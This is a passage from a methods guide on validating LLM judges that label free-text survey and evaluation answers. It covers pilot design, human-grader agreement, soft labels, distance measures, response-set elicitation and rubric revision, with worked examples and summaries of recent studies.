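Restricting the model to one option gave the best accuracy on all three votes, and free text did not improve it. Classifying free text into one option was the most robust method, by a small margin. Models with 1 to 3 billion parameters were unreliable with every method, and none had a robustness above 0.34. In distributional fit, most methods were far better than the first-token method on the 2025 German vote, but none was significantly better on the 2016 US vote.

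The last two rows are the most useful for choosing between soft and hard labels, because both methods classified the same free texts. On all four surveys, asking for a distribution brought the group shares closer to the real ones, but asking for one option predicted individuals better. The two methods that skipped free text, "one option" and "stated distribution", show the same trade-off on each survey. This makes sense because if people with a certain profile split 60 to 40 between two candidates, a hard label assigns them all to the first candidate, while a soft label can reproduce the split. Most of the differences are small, and the researchers did not test them directly.

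The study measures how well models simulate people, not how accurately a judge labels free text. A judge can map a text to the right option and still be scored as wrong because the model that wrote the text misjudged the person. The study leaves open whether its results apply to benchmarks or to studies of a model's own views. The poor results for token probabilities come from models predicting a stranger's vote. A judge that is given the answer has an easier task and may do better.

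### Choosing a method

The first consideration is how closely the answers match the wording of the options, which depends largely on whether respondents saw the options. The length of the answers and the type of options come next.

| Answers | Options | Method to start with |
|---|---|---|
| Short, options visible | Any, with letters or distinctive wording | String matching, with a judge for the answers it can't place |
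| Short, options hidden | Names, numbers or facts | A judge that picks one option or N |
| Short, options hidden | Points on a scale | Embedding similarity to anchor statements, checked against a judge |
| Long, or with conditions and hedges | Opinions or actions | A judge that scores each option with the whole list in view |
| Very many, of a kind that people have already labelled | Fixed for the whole project | A classifier trained on those labels |

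When string matching leaves only a few answers unlabeled, the judge adds little to the cost. For long answers, it's usually better to skip string matching, because an answer that discusses several options will contain words from all of them.

Access to token probabilities matters mainly when the evaluator wants to measure the judge's uncertainty about a single choice. If they are available, the evaluator can get the weights from one call with lettered options and no reasoning, provided they check how much probability falls outside the options. Otherwise, they can estimate the weights from five to ten samples with shuffled options. Neither method replaces match scores when an answer fits two options, such as "I'd email her and copy in our manager". A judge forced to pick one letter might choose A every time, and both methods would then give A a weight near 1 and B almost nothing.

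Answers to the question about the colleague's error are free text and often conditional, so a judge would score A, B and C separately under the commitment rubric, which allows only 0, 0.5 and 1. With three defined levels, the judge's preference for round numbers does no harm. If two options both score 1, the answer expresses both.

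## Checking graders when several options are reasonable

A model judge labels every answer, so the evaluator has to check a sample of its labels against those of human graders. This is simple when each answer has one right label, but if two careful people can read an answer differently, low agreement may come from ambiguity in the answers, the human graders' habits or the judge's mistakes, and a single agreement figure can't show which.

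### Planning the pilot

About 100 answers, each labelled by three people, are usually enough to decide whether a judge can replace a human grader. *AltRA-Test* (2026) presents a statistical test for this decision. Across 20 datasets, judges that passed the test with 300 items usually also passed with about 100, and the extra items mainly made it easier to compare judges. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), an earlier test of the same kind, needed 100 to 150 items in its stricter setting and about half as many in its looser one. On three datasets, the judge failed regardless of the number of items.

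A hundred answers give only a rough estimate of how often the judge and a person agree. If they agree on 80 of them, the standard error is 4 percentage points, so the true rate could easily be 73% or 87%.

Panels of three also gave the same results as panels of up to ten in *AltRA-Test*, even on six datasets where people often disagree. That finding applies to the overall verdict on a judge, but three votes give little information about any single answer. An evaluator who wants to compare the judge's weights with people's, answer by answer, should put more graders on fewer answers. For example, they could use ten graders on 30 answers instead of three on 100, since both require 300 grades.

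Only some answers need more than one grader. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), one expert labelled 320 responses, and a second expert labelled 100 of those without seeing the first expert's labels or the judge's. The study used all 320 responses to test the judge and the 100 labelled by both experts to measure how well people agreed. The pilot should use answers to the evaluator's own question, because results don't carry over well from other tasks. Norman and colleagues found that judges moved by up to 14 places in a ranking of 21 when the benchmark changed.

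A random sample may contain few difficult answers, so it helps to add some on purpose. *From Images to Tasks* (2026) had two models list the capabilities needed for each of 864 benchmark tasks, and a third model settled the 500 cases where the lists differed. To choose cases for a human check, the researchers measured the lists' overlap by Jaccard similarity, the number of items on both lists divided by the number on at least one. They took all 11 cases with no overlap, 30 of the 121 with low overlap, 20 of the 328 with moderate overlap and 10 of the 40 with high overlap.

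Such a sample makes the whole collection look harder than it is, so the evaluator has to weight the results. Suppose two judges disagree on 200 of 1,000 answers, and people check 50 of those and 50 of the other 800. If the main judge matches people on 60% of the disputed answers and 95% of the undisputed ones, the plain average is 77.5%. The weighted estimate for all 1,000 answers is 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 95%, or 88%.

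The undisputed answers belong in the sample because two judges can agree on a wrong label. The human check in *From Images to Tasks* covered only disputed tasks, so it could not reveal errors in the 364 tasks on which both models agreed. In *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, Kim (2026) gives a statistical basis for having people rate some types of answer more than others. The judge rates every answer, and people rate a subsample that includes more of the types for which the judge's ratings predict human ratings poorly.

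For the question about the colleague's error, a pilot might use 100 randomly chosen answers and another 50 on which two judges disagree. Three people would label each answer independently, and the main judge would label each one several times, with the options in a different order each time.

### Repeat runs, other judges and people

Running the same judge several times shows how much of its labelling is chance. *Rating Roulette* (2025) ran three judges three times each on MT-Bench. Krippendorff's alpha between runs was 0.265 for Llama 3.1, 0.507 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.563 for Qwen 3. Even Qwen 3 gave the same verdict in all three runs only 61.3% of the time. In its tests on summaries, going up to five runs made no significant difference to a judge's consistency. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) used 50 runs per question and found that majority voting over more runs improved reliability up to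 about 20 runs, with little gain after that. Three to five runs are therefore enough to show that a judge is unstable, but more are needed to average out the instability.

Small variation can still matter for rankings. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, had GPT-4o mini judge 200 items per task ten times. The 95% confidence intervals for the average scores were 0.009 to 0.021 wide, which was narrow enough to separate strong models from weak ones but about as wide as the gap between models ranked next to each other.

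Stability doesn't make a judge right, which is why *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) reports self-consistency separately from agreement with people.

Comparing judges shows whether the labels depend on the choice of model. Answers on which the judges disagree are worth having people read. Agreement is weaker evidence because models with similar training may misread an answer in the same way.

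To interpret a grader's agreement with people, we need to know how well people agree with each other on the same answers. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, the judge's kappa with the expert was 0.52 on one category of labels, which would look poor without the two experts' kappa of 0.54 for comparison. The distinction was evidently hard for the experts as well as the judge, though they may have had trouble with different responses. In *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (2026), two people used the judge's instructions to decide whether a response included an argument, dismissed it or left it out. Disagreement was concentrated on "dismissed" in all three pairings of the two people and the judge, which suggests that the category is difficult rather than that the judge has a particular fault.

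Splitting the results by how much people agreed also helps, because it shows differences that a single average would hide. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) had five people label each item, and all five agreed on only about a quarter of the items. With a two-way scale, the judge scored 0.755 for agreement with the most common label when two people had chosen that label, and 0.80 when three or four had.

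Finally, the evaluator should test the label that goes into the results. If a judge scores A, B and C separately and gets each score right 90% of the time, with independent errors, all three will be right for only 73% of answers. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) similarly validated its final labels, because a pipeline can get most small decisions right and still combine them badly.

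### What to report

Published studies often leave out what a reader needs to interpret an agreement figure. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026) reviewed 284 papers on long-form text generation by hand and found that many omitted important details of their human evaluations. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation*, examined 24 papers and systems that use model judges. The papers handled ties, refusals and abstentions in different ways and almost never presented this as a deliberate choice. The paper ends with a checklist of eleven practices:

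| Practice | Reason |
|---|---|
| 1. Name the type of label before the statistic: yes or no, a preference between two answers, an ordered score, a continuous score, or categories with abstention | The type determines which statistics make sense |
| 2. For yes-or-no labels, report at most one of Pearson's, Spearman's and Kendall's correlations, phi and the Matthews coefficient | All five have the same value on such data |
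| 3. Report accuracy together with a statistic such as kappa | Accuracy misleads when one label dominates |
| 4. Report the full table of human labels against judge labels, or at least precision and recall | It shows whether the judge is too strict or too lenient |
| 5. Mark a criterion "not applicable", with its counts, if a grader gave every item the same label | Correlations are undefined there |
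| 6. State how every figure treats abstentions, ties and invalid outputs | Each treatment answers a different question |
| 7. Report the rates of abstentions, ties and invalid outputs | A change can be an early sign of trouble |
| 8. If abstentions are left out, report how many items remain | The remaining items may be the easy ones |
| 9. With three or more categories, state how much each kind of disagreement counts | Otherwise the software's default decides |
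| 10. State whether the figure pools all decisions, averages over criteria or uses one verdict per item | A common, easy criterion can dominate a pooled figure |
| 11. For several judges, report one statistic for their agreement and a table for each judge | Fleiss' kappa and alpha nearly coincide on yes-or-no labels |

Kappa is worth reporting alongside phi because a gap between them shows that the graders say "fits" at different rates. Suppose a person and a judge both say "fits" for 40 of 100 answers, the judge alone says it for another 20, and both say "does not fit" for the remaining 40. Phi is 0.67 and kappa is 0.62. They would be equal if both graders said "fits" equally often. You need the table of counts to see that the judge is the more lenient grader.

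The treatment of abstentions can change the result more. In a worked example by Rao and Callison-Burch, a person and a judge each label 100 items as "met", "unmet" or "cannot assess". They agree on 30 "met" items, 20 "unmet" items and 10 "cannot assess" items.

| Treatment of "cannot assess" | Items | Accuracy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out any item with an abstention | 70 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
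| Count it as "unmet" | 100 | 0.70 | 0.39 |
| Keep it as a third category | 100 | 0.60 | 0.37 |

When graders map answers to options, N can be a finding about the respondent, so the evaluator should normally keep it as a separate category.

A judge that scores three options for each of 100 answers makes 300 decisions, but misreading one answer can make all three of its scores wrong. To estimate the error margin, the evaluator should therefore repeatedly resample whole answers and recalculate the statistic each time. Resampling single decisions would make the result look more precise than it is.

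The checklist assumes that the human labels are reliable. Rao and Callison-Burch acknowledge that this is doubtful for subjective tasks, where some disagreement between people is information worth keeping.

### Disagreement as a source of labels

Researchers who train language classifiers kept such disagreement in their data long before model judges existed. In *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025) report that researchers have doubted for more than twenty years that every expression has one clear interpretation. Many concluded that datasets should preserve annotators' different labels, and some turned the votes into soft labels for training and testing. *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (2020) collected 100 judgments for each pair of sentences on whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did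 neither, and used the vote shares as the target for a model's probabilities.

The Learning With Disagreements competitions of 2021, 2023 and 2025 gave researchers shared data for this work. In 2025, systems had to predict the distribution of labels for each item and, as a separate task, each annotator's label. In that year's paraphrase data, four people rated the pair "Have you seen an alien craft?" and "Have you ever seen an alien?" on a scale from −5 to 5. They gave −3, −1, 4 and 5. The average, 1.25, is not close to any of the four ratings, so the distribution describes them much better.

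### Distances between soft labels

The evaluator needs a measure of distance to compare a judge's weights with people's vote shares. Here, p is an option's share of people's votes and q is the weight the judge gives it. For all four measures below, 0 means the labels are identical.

*Squared error* adds up (p − q)² over the options. It counts one large error more heavily than several small ones. Some papers divide the sum by the number of options.

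*Total variation* is half the sum of |p − q|. It is the share of votes that would have to move to turn one label into the other. Manhattan distance is the full sum.

*Jensen-Shannon divergence* is the mean of Σ p log₂(p/m) and Σ q log₂(q/m), where p and q are the weights the two labels give each option and m = (p + q)/2. An option with zero weight in one label adds nothing to that label's sum. The result is between 0 and 1, and it rises sharply when one label gives weight to an option to which the other gives none.

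*Wasserstein distance* is for ordered options. *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025* (2025) describes it as the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the amount of weight moved times the distance it travels.

Suppose people's votes on the answer "I'd talk to her first and tell our manager if she didn't fix it" are 0.3 for A, 0.7 for B and 0 for C. Three judges give different weights. For the Wasserstein distance, we order the options by when the manager would hear of the error: at once (A), perhaps later (B) or never (C).

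| | A | B | C | Squared error | Total variation | Jensen-Shannon | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | | | | |
| Judge 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| Judge 2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| Judge 3 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.40 |

Each judge has put 0.2 of the weight on the wrong option, so they all have the same squared error and total variation. For Judge 2, the averages m are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. The people's sum is 0.7 × log₂(0.7/0.6), or 0.156. The judge's sum is 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.6) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.1), or 0.068. Their mean is 0.11, nearly four times Judge 1's figure, because Judge 2 gives weight to "say nothing", which nobody chose. Judge 3 moved its misplaced weight two steps, from A to C, which doubles the Wasserstein distance.

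Total variation is the easiest to explain, and Jensen-Shannon divergence is useful when putting weight on an impossible option is a serious mistake. *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* reports the square root of the divergence, so a reader should check which version a paper uses. Wasserstein distance requires options with a real order, and N doesn't fit into one. Leonardelli and colleagues used Manhattan distance for unordered labels and Wasserstein distance for ratings. They dropped cross-entropy, which the earlier competitions had used, after Rizzi and colleagues showed in 2024 that it behaves counterintuitively.

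Any of these distances can give a misleadingly good score to a judge that is uncertain about every item. *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) notes that a model predicting about 0.5 everywhere scores well on contested items, where the votes are also near 0.5. The paper therefore also checks whether the model is most uncertain on the items people disagree on.

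When a panel is small, sampling noise alone can separate its votes from a judge's probabilities. If 70% of all possible graders would choose B and the rest A, a judge that assigns exactly 0.7 to B will still have an average total variation distance of about 0.11 from the votes of ten graders, and about 0.04 from the votes of a hundred. A judge with an average distance of 0.12 from panels of ten may therefore be nearly perfect.

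### What a forced choice hides

When a grader thinks that both A and B are reasonable but has to pick one, the choice may depend on habit. This flaw in vote shares remains even with a hundred graders, and no distance measure can fix it. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes forced choice, where the grader selects one option, from response-set elicitation, where the grader selects every option that could reasonably apply.

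Suppose 30% of graders accept only B for the colleague answer, 20% accept only A and 50% accept both. If those who accept both pick B 80% of the time, the forced-choice votes are

- A: 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.3
- B: 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.7.

If they pick B only 20% of the time, B gets 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4 and A gets 0.6. The majority changes from B to A, although every grader reads the answer as before.

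Guerdan and colleagues write this as O = Fθ, where θ lists the share of graders with each response set, F holds the probability that a grader with a given set picks each option, and O is the resulting vote distribution. An option's acceptance share is the fraction of graders whose response set includes it. In both cases above, the acceptance shares are 0.7 for A and 0.8 for B. They can add up to more than 1 because graders who accept both options count towards each.

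An evaluator can't recover the response sets from the votes alone. A share of 0.7 for B could also come from graders who each accept just one option, 70% of them B and 30% A. Knowing how graders break ties isn't enough either. If graders who accept both pick B 80% of the time, then 50% accepting only B, 25% only A and 25% both would also produce 0.7. Guerdan and colleagues prove that the votes determine the response sets only if the task is fully specified, meaning that graders have a separate choice for every combination they might consider reasonable. A yes-or-no task can meet this condition with a third option, "maybe", and an instruction to use it whenever both answers are reasonable.

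This can lead an evaluator to choose the wrong judge. Suppose the people are those who pick B 80% of the time when they accept both, and two judges label the same answer many times:

| | Only A | Only B | Both | Votes for A, B | Acceptance of A, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20% | 30% | 50% | 0.3, 0.7 | 0.7, 0.8 |
| Judge 1 | 20% | 30% | 50% | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.7, 0.8 |
| Judge 2 | 30% | 70% | 0% | 0.3, 0.7 | 0.3, 0.7 |

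Judge 1 reads the answer as people do but usually picks A when it accepts both options. Judge 2 never accepts both. Comparing votes makes Judge 2 look perfect and gives Judge 1 a total variation of 0.3. Comparing acceptance shares gives a squared error of 0 for Judge 1 and 0.17 for Judge 2. A better distance measure would not fix the vote comparison, because Judge 2's vote distribution already matches people's.

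The model assumes that a grader's pick depends only on the answer and the grader's response set, not on who the grader is. But managers might usually break a tie by picking "tell the manager" and other employees by picking "speak to the colleague", so a habit measured in one group may not hold in another. The fuller version, O = F(Eθ), adds grader error, which the main analysis leaves out. E gives the probability that a careless grader reports a different response set from the one they would give after careful thought. This version also assumes that errors don't depend on the individual grader.

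### The experiments

Guerdan and colleagues first simulated 50 judges on 100 items, with between 2 and 10 options. When the task was fully specified, or when people and judges tended to break ties the same way, all the agreement measures led to similarly good judges. When people and judges tended to break ties in opposite ways, measures that compare only the top option led to poor judges. One rating per item on a fully specified task also led to judges as good as those chosen with three ratings per item on an underspecified task.

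In these simulations, grader error changed the order of the judges less than tie-breaking did, because it affected only the human ratings. This result assumes that the judges themselves made no such errors, which may not be true of real judges.

The main experiments used 9 commercial language models as judges on 11 existing rating tasks, covering subjects such as toxicity, relevance and factual accuracy. The researchers measured how well each judge would perform in later use, partly by checking whether it made the same decisions as people at a given threshold, for example flagging a comment if at least half of the graders would accept "toxic". Judges chosen with forced-choice ratings performed up to 31% worse than judges chosen with response sets. In an earlier version of the paper, which used eight judges, the best judge of toxicity by response sets came second to last by forced choice.

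The 31% gap is the largest, so evaluators should not expect it on every task. The human response sets were also simulated, because the existing datasets contained only forced choices. The researchers assumed a probability, β, that a grader who chose the negative option would also have accepted the positive one, and repeated the analysis for several values of β. The models actually received both instructions, one to select a single option and the other to select all that could reasonably apply.

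The same calculation works for the colleague answer. The acceptance share of B is its vote share plus β times the share of graders who chose A. When graders who accept both usually pick B, A gets 0.3 of the votes and a third of the graders who chose it also accept B, so the acceptance share of B is 0.7 + 0.33 × 0.3 = 0.8. When they usually pick A, A gets 0.6 of the votes and two thirds of the graders who chose it also accept B, so the acceptance share is again 0.4 + 0.67 × 0.6 = 0.8. An evaluator who knows β can correct the votes, but β has to come from data because it differs between these two cases even though the readings are identical.

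The experiments are strong evidence that tie-breaking can distort the choice of a judge, but weaker evidence of how often it does. That depends on how many real graders would accept more than one option.

### Collecting response sets

Asking a model judge for response sets instead of forced choices doesn't increase the number of calls, and the judge still returns only a few letters. For people, the effort depends on the number of options. With two, marking both may be easier than choosing one. With ten, graders have to consider each option separately, and there are 1,023 possible response sets. The evaluator rarely needs the frequency of every set, though, because the squared error that Guerdan and colleagues recommend requires only ten acceptance shares, one for each option.

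Response sets don't remove the need for several graders. Guerdan and colleagues found that one to three ratings per item captured too little of the variation to select judges well, whichever measure they used. Panels of three, as in *AltRA-Test*, may be enough to show that a judge is an acceptable substitute for a person, but choosing the best of several similar judges requires better estimates for each answer.

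Graders also need explicit instructions to mark every reasonable option. In one dataset that Leonardelli and colleagues used, four annotators could give each of 500 items one or more labels, explaining each label. They wrote 1,933 explanations, fewer than one per annotator per item, so multiple labels were probably uncommon. Perhaps most items seemed clear to each annotator, or perhaps people usually stop at one label when they are allowed to.

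"Reasonable" also needs a definition. One grader may accept A and B for "I'd email her and copy in our manager" because the respondent would do both. Another may accept A and B for "I'd make sure it got fixed" because either is a possible guess. The response sets are the same, although the second respondent has committed to neither option. Under the commitment rubric, graders should be told to mark each option that a careful reader could say the respondent would carry out, and to use N when there is none. The method also needs a fixed list of options, so it doesn't suit match scores on a continuous scale unless the evaluator first sets a cut-off for acceptance.

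If the budget doesn't allow response sets for the whole pilot, the evaluator can estimate β from a small sample in which the same grader gives both a forced choice and a response set for each item. Guerdan and colleagues suggest about 100 of these paired ratings. In the pilot on the colleague's error, each grader could mark all the acceptable options and then circle the one they would choose if they had to pick only one. A hundred paired ratings give only a rough estimate of β, particularly if few graders mark more than one option, so the evaluator should recalculate the judges' ranking with a higher and a lower value.

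## Revising a rubric after graders disagree

After the pilot, the evaluator has a set of answers that graders labelled differently. Rewording the rubric resolves only the disagreements that an unclear rubric caused. For *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications on annotation quality and interviewed ten researchers from annotation teams. They distinguish five sources of annotation problems: error, ambiguity, impossibility, subjectivity and the annotator's identity. All five can look the same in the finished labels, but they need different changes to the process.

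### Sorting disagreements by cause

When graders map answers to options, a similar list of five causes covers most cases.

| Cause | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear rubric | Graders understand the answer alike but apply different rules | Reword the rule or add one |
| Ambiguous answer | Graders apply the same rule but understand the answer differently | Keep a soft label, and make the question more specific next time |
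| Overlapping options | The same two options compete on many answers, and graders accept both | Change the options, or let graders mark both |
| Careless grading | A grader changes the label on a second reading | Correct the label, and retrain the grader if it keeps happening |
| Differing values | Graders agree on the facts and the rule but not on whether the conduct qualifies | Report vote shares, and recruit graders from the relevant groups |

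To find out why graders disagreed, the evaluator returns each disputed answer to its graders, mixed with undisputed ones, without showing them anyone else's label. Some graders will correct a careless mistake, such as labeling "I wouldn't say nothing" as C (say nothing). Graders who keep their label write one sentence on what the respondent would do and quote the rule they applied.

Suppose two graders disagree about whether "I'd let our manager know at our next meeting" matches option A, "tell the manager at once". Both write that the respondent would tell the manager after a delay, but only one thinks option A allows a delay. Adding a rule about delays would settle this. For "I'd take it up with her", one grader writes that the respondent would go to the colleague, and the other writes that the respondent would go to the manager, who is also a woman. No rule can settle this disagreement,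 because "her" could refer to either woman.

Differences in graders' values matter more when they have to judge whether a plan is "respectful" or "responsible" than when they only have to identify what a respondent would do, because two graders can agree on every fact and still judge the plan differently. Forcing them to agree would replace one group's view with another's.

When graders disagree, the evaluator should first correct any labels that violate the guidelines. *ClimateCause* (2026), a dataset of causal statements in climate reports, did this before a third annotator and a majority vote settled the remaining disagreements. Voting first could make a mistaken label official. For soft labels, the evaluator should stop before the vote and keep the disagreement that remains.

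Many disagreements disappear when graders review them. The annotators of *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset on toxic comments, first gave identical answers on 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. They then reviewed their disagreements, corrected errors, and counted different labels as agreement if they considered them equally correct. After this, agreement was at least 72% on every question. People may be reluctant to call their own label an error, so someone else should check a few of these decisions.

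A rubric can be unclear even if graders rarely all disagree with one another. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) refined its guidelines on about 50 pilot samples and then had five people label each item. All five gave different labels on only about 1% of items, which the paper takes as evidence that the remaining disagreements did not come from unclear guidelines. But a vague rule usually has two plausible readings, which would split five graders three to two.

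Counting the causes of disagreement shows how many disputes a revision could resolve. If graders disagree on 30 answers and the rubric caused 8 of those disagreements, even perfect rewording would leave 22.

### How much the rubric explains

In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) measured how much expert disagreement depends on the criterion being applied. HealthBench is a benchmark of medical conversations in which physicians decide whether a model's response meets a written criterion. The data cover 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, nearly all with two graders. Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases.

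Differences among the 34 criteria explained 15.8% of the variation in physicians' verdicts, but only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed. Differences in physicians' overall strictness explained 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. Most disagreement came from the particular combination of conversation, response and criterion. This suggests that rewriting the few worst criteria would leave most of the disagreement in place. Better wording could still help if all 34 criteria share a weakness, because a shared weakness would not show up as a difference between them.

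Missing information had a clearer effect. Through a separate consensus process, physicians had tagged some of the conversations by type of uncertainty:

| Type of uncertainty | Cases | Physicians disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Medical knowledge itself is unsettled | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Context is missing or the phrasing is ambiguous | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Missing context or ambiguous phrasing multiplied the odds of disagreement by 2.55, while unsettled medical knowledge made no detectable difference. Physicians can apparently agree that a response handles an open question well. Rewriting the question can supply missing context, for example by stating how serious the colleague's error is. These tags explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. No physician graded the same case twice, so it is unknown how much of the remaining variation comes from individual physicians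 grading inconsistently.

Such disagreement limits how often any judge can agree with physicians. When two physicians split, a judge can match only one of them. If every case had two graders, a judge that matched every unanimous verdict would agree with individual physicians at most 89% of the time (77.5% plus half of 22.5%). An evaluator who keeps revising the rubric to exceed this limit is wasting effort.

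### Rewriting the clauses on which judges disagree

Human labels are expensive, so it would help if a rubric could be revised using only disagreement among model judges. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested this with five judges: Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. An editor model, also Claude Opus 5.5, first split each rubric into clauses, except on HealthBench, where the 34 official criteria were used as the clauses. The judges then marked each clause as pass, fail or not applicable on a fifth of the data.

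For each clause, Han and Kim calculated how often the ten pairs of judges disagreed. The editor rewrote the most disputed clauses once, up to five per rubric and never more than half of the clauses. It received the disputed items and the judges' reasons but no human labels. If the judges had unanimously passed some items and unanimously failed others, the new clause also came with examples of each.

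Added examples and context can raise agreement on their own, so Han and Kim used a control version in which the editor applied the same instructions to clauses drawn at random from those it had not selected. Each version had 23 edited clauses. If both versions had improved equally, choosing the contested clauses would have made no difference.

Han and Kim's test used three datasets with existing human labels: 400 of SummEval's news summaries, which three experts had rated on four qualities; 1,000 HealthBench items; and 360 dialogue replies from USR Topical-Chat, which three annotators had rated on six qualities. The judges scored the remaining four fifths of the data under six versions of each rubric, including the original, a single rewrite made without information about disagreement, and a published grading prompt. This took 129,770 judge requests.

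Han and Kim measured agreement among the judges with Krippendorff's alpha. They compared the judges' combined scores with people's using Kendall's tau on SummEval, the average F1 of the two verdicts on HealthBench, and Spearman's rank correlation on USR. They decided in advance that a change in alpha would count only if it was at least 0.05 and its 95% interval excluded zero. The table gives each difference with its interval.

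| Comparison | SummEval | HealthBench | USR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha, contested edits minus original | +0.069 (0.046 to 0.092) | −0.012 (−0.031 to 0.007) | +0.027 (0.007 to 0.047) |
| Alpha, contested edits minus control edits | +0.074 (0.047 to 0.097) | +0.003 (−0.017 to 0.023) | +0.007 (−0.009 to 0.023) |
| Agreement with people, contested edits minus original | −0.007 (−0.037 to 0.021) | −0.023 (−0.043 to −0.003) | +0.005 (−0.011 to 0.023) |
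| Agreement with people, contested edits minus control edits | −0.022 (−0.043 to 0.000) | −0.007 (−0.027 to 0.013) | −0.012 (−0.025 to 0.001) |

On SummEval, rewriting the contested clauses raised alpha from 0.577 to 0.646, while the control edits left it at 0.572. Disagreement among the judges therefore showed which clauses they interpreted differently. But after the rewrite, the judges agreed no more with the experts than before. Given the interval for tau, a gain of more than about 0.02 is unlikely, and a small loss is possible.

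On the other two datasets, no comparison met the criteria. The gain in alpha on USR was too small to count, and neither that gain nor the apparent loss of human agreement on HealthBench was significant after correcting for nine tests. The last row shows that on all three datasets, the judges agreed slightly less with people after edits to the contested clauses than after edits to the others. No single difference is significant, but the pattern does not support using agreement among judges as the goal of a revision.

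The HealthBench result is weak evidence about whether the method works on medical criteria. The editor rewrote only 5 of the 34 criteria. Those five covered 15% of the test items, so a 0.07 rise in alpha on those items would have raised the overall alpha by only about 0.01. None of the five new clauses came with examples. On USR, the judges already agreed well on several qualities, so there was less room for agreement to improve.

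The design has other limits. Three of the five judges and the editor are Claude models, so the edits may suit the Claude judges best. The editor had one attempt at each clause, and Han and Kim tried no other editor. The human labels came from each dataset's original guidelines, so the study can't show whether people who read the new clauses would have labelled differently. After trial runs, Han and Kim also changed some settings, including the Google judge, but they made these changes before the evaluation began and list them all.

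Even a single grading error can be hard to diagnose. In the trial runs, one HealthBench criterion fails any response that asks the user a follow-up question. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that a response consisting only of questions should fail, but then recorded the criterion as met. GPT-6 Luna also passed the response, without an explanation. Han and Kim attribute this to ambiguity in a negative criterion, but the text already included an instruction to record "false" if any step failed. Careless grading explains Haiku's error at least as well. The procedure later selected five criteria to rewrite, and this was not one of them.

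### Agreement on a reading that people don't share

An editor given only the judges' disagreement can find a vague clause but can't determine which reading people had in mind. Suppose 20 of 100 answers contain the word "probably", and the rubric has no rule for it. People treat it as a manner of speaking and give option B a weight of 1. Three of five judges do the same, and two give B 0.5, so the majority matches people on all 20 answers. If the editor then adds a rule that "probably" means 0.5, all five judges give B 0.5 on these answers and disagree with people.

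LLM judges can also interpret a rubric the same way before anyone revises it. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compared five LLM judges with three people on 1,182 answers in eight Indian languages. The table gives the average correlation between pairs of raters, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Quality rated | Two judges | Two people | A judge and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
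| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 |
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 |

On linguistic acceptability and hallucinations, the judges agreed with each other about as much as people agreed with each other, but they agreed much less with people. An evaluator who compared the judges only with each other would miss this. The gap was smaller on task quality, which depends on requirements that a grader can check. Task quality was the only such criterion in the study, so the result is weak evidence for a general rule about objective criteria.

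Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that adding judges doesn't solve the problem, because averaging brings the scores closer to what the judges have in common. Their figures, converted from angles to correlations, support a milder conclusion: averaging five judges cancelled their individual errors and closed much of the gap between one judge and one person, but not all of it. On linguistic acceptability, the correlation with the average of two people was about 0.25 for one judge, 0.38 for five judges averaged and 0.43 for a third person. On hallucinations, the figures were 0.29, 0.41 and 0.44.

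In *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, Song, Zheng and Xu (2026) suspect that judges agree partly because they all reward polish. In their main example, judges gave more than 9 out of 10 to a business plan for a tutoring company in China, although a 2021 policy had banned that kind of business. When the judges had to state relevant knowledge before scoring, Claude 4.5 Opus lowered its score from 9.3 to 6.5 and GPT-5.1 gave 3.7, while Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed at 9.9.

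Song and colleagues also tested how much agreement comes from sharing a rubric. When each judge wrote its own, the average correlation between judges was 0.22 on one model's texts and 0.25 on another's. When the judges shared only the names of five qualities, such as style and structure, it rose to 0.54 and 0.70. Song and colleagues treat most of this agreement as an artefact, but we should expect judges to disagree when they measure different things, and a rubric is meant to have them measure the same things. The study had no human labels, so it can't show which scores were better. The business plan is stronger evidence, because the judges agreed on a high score while missing a fact that anyone could check.

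### Conventions that the rubric leaves out

Judges may also share a reading because they lack information the human graders had. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* compared three language models with two decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. Despite their different designs, the judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels on all seven sets of material with ordered rating levels. When Jev, one of the decision models, was most confident and wrong, the language models gave the same answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% expected if their errors were independent.

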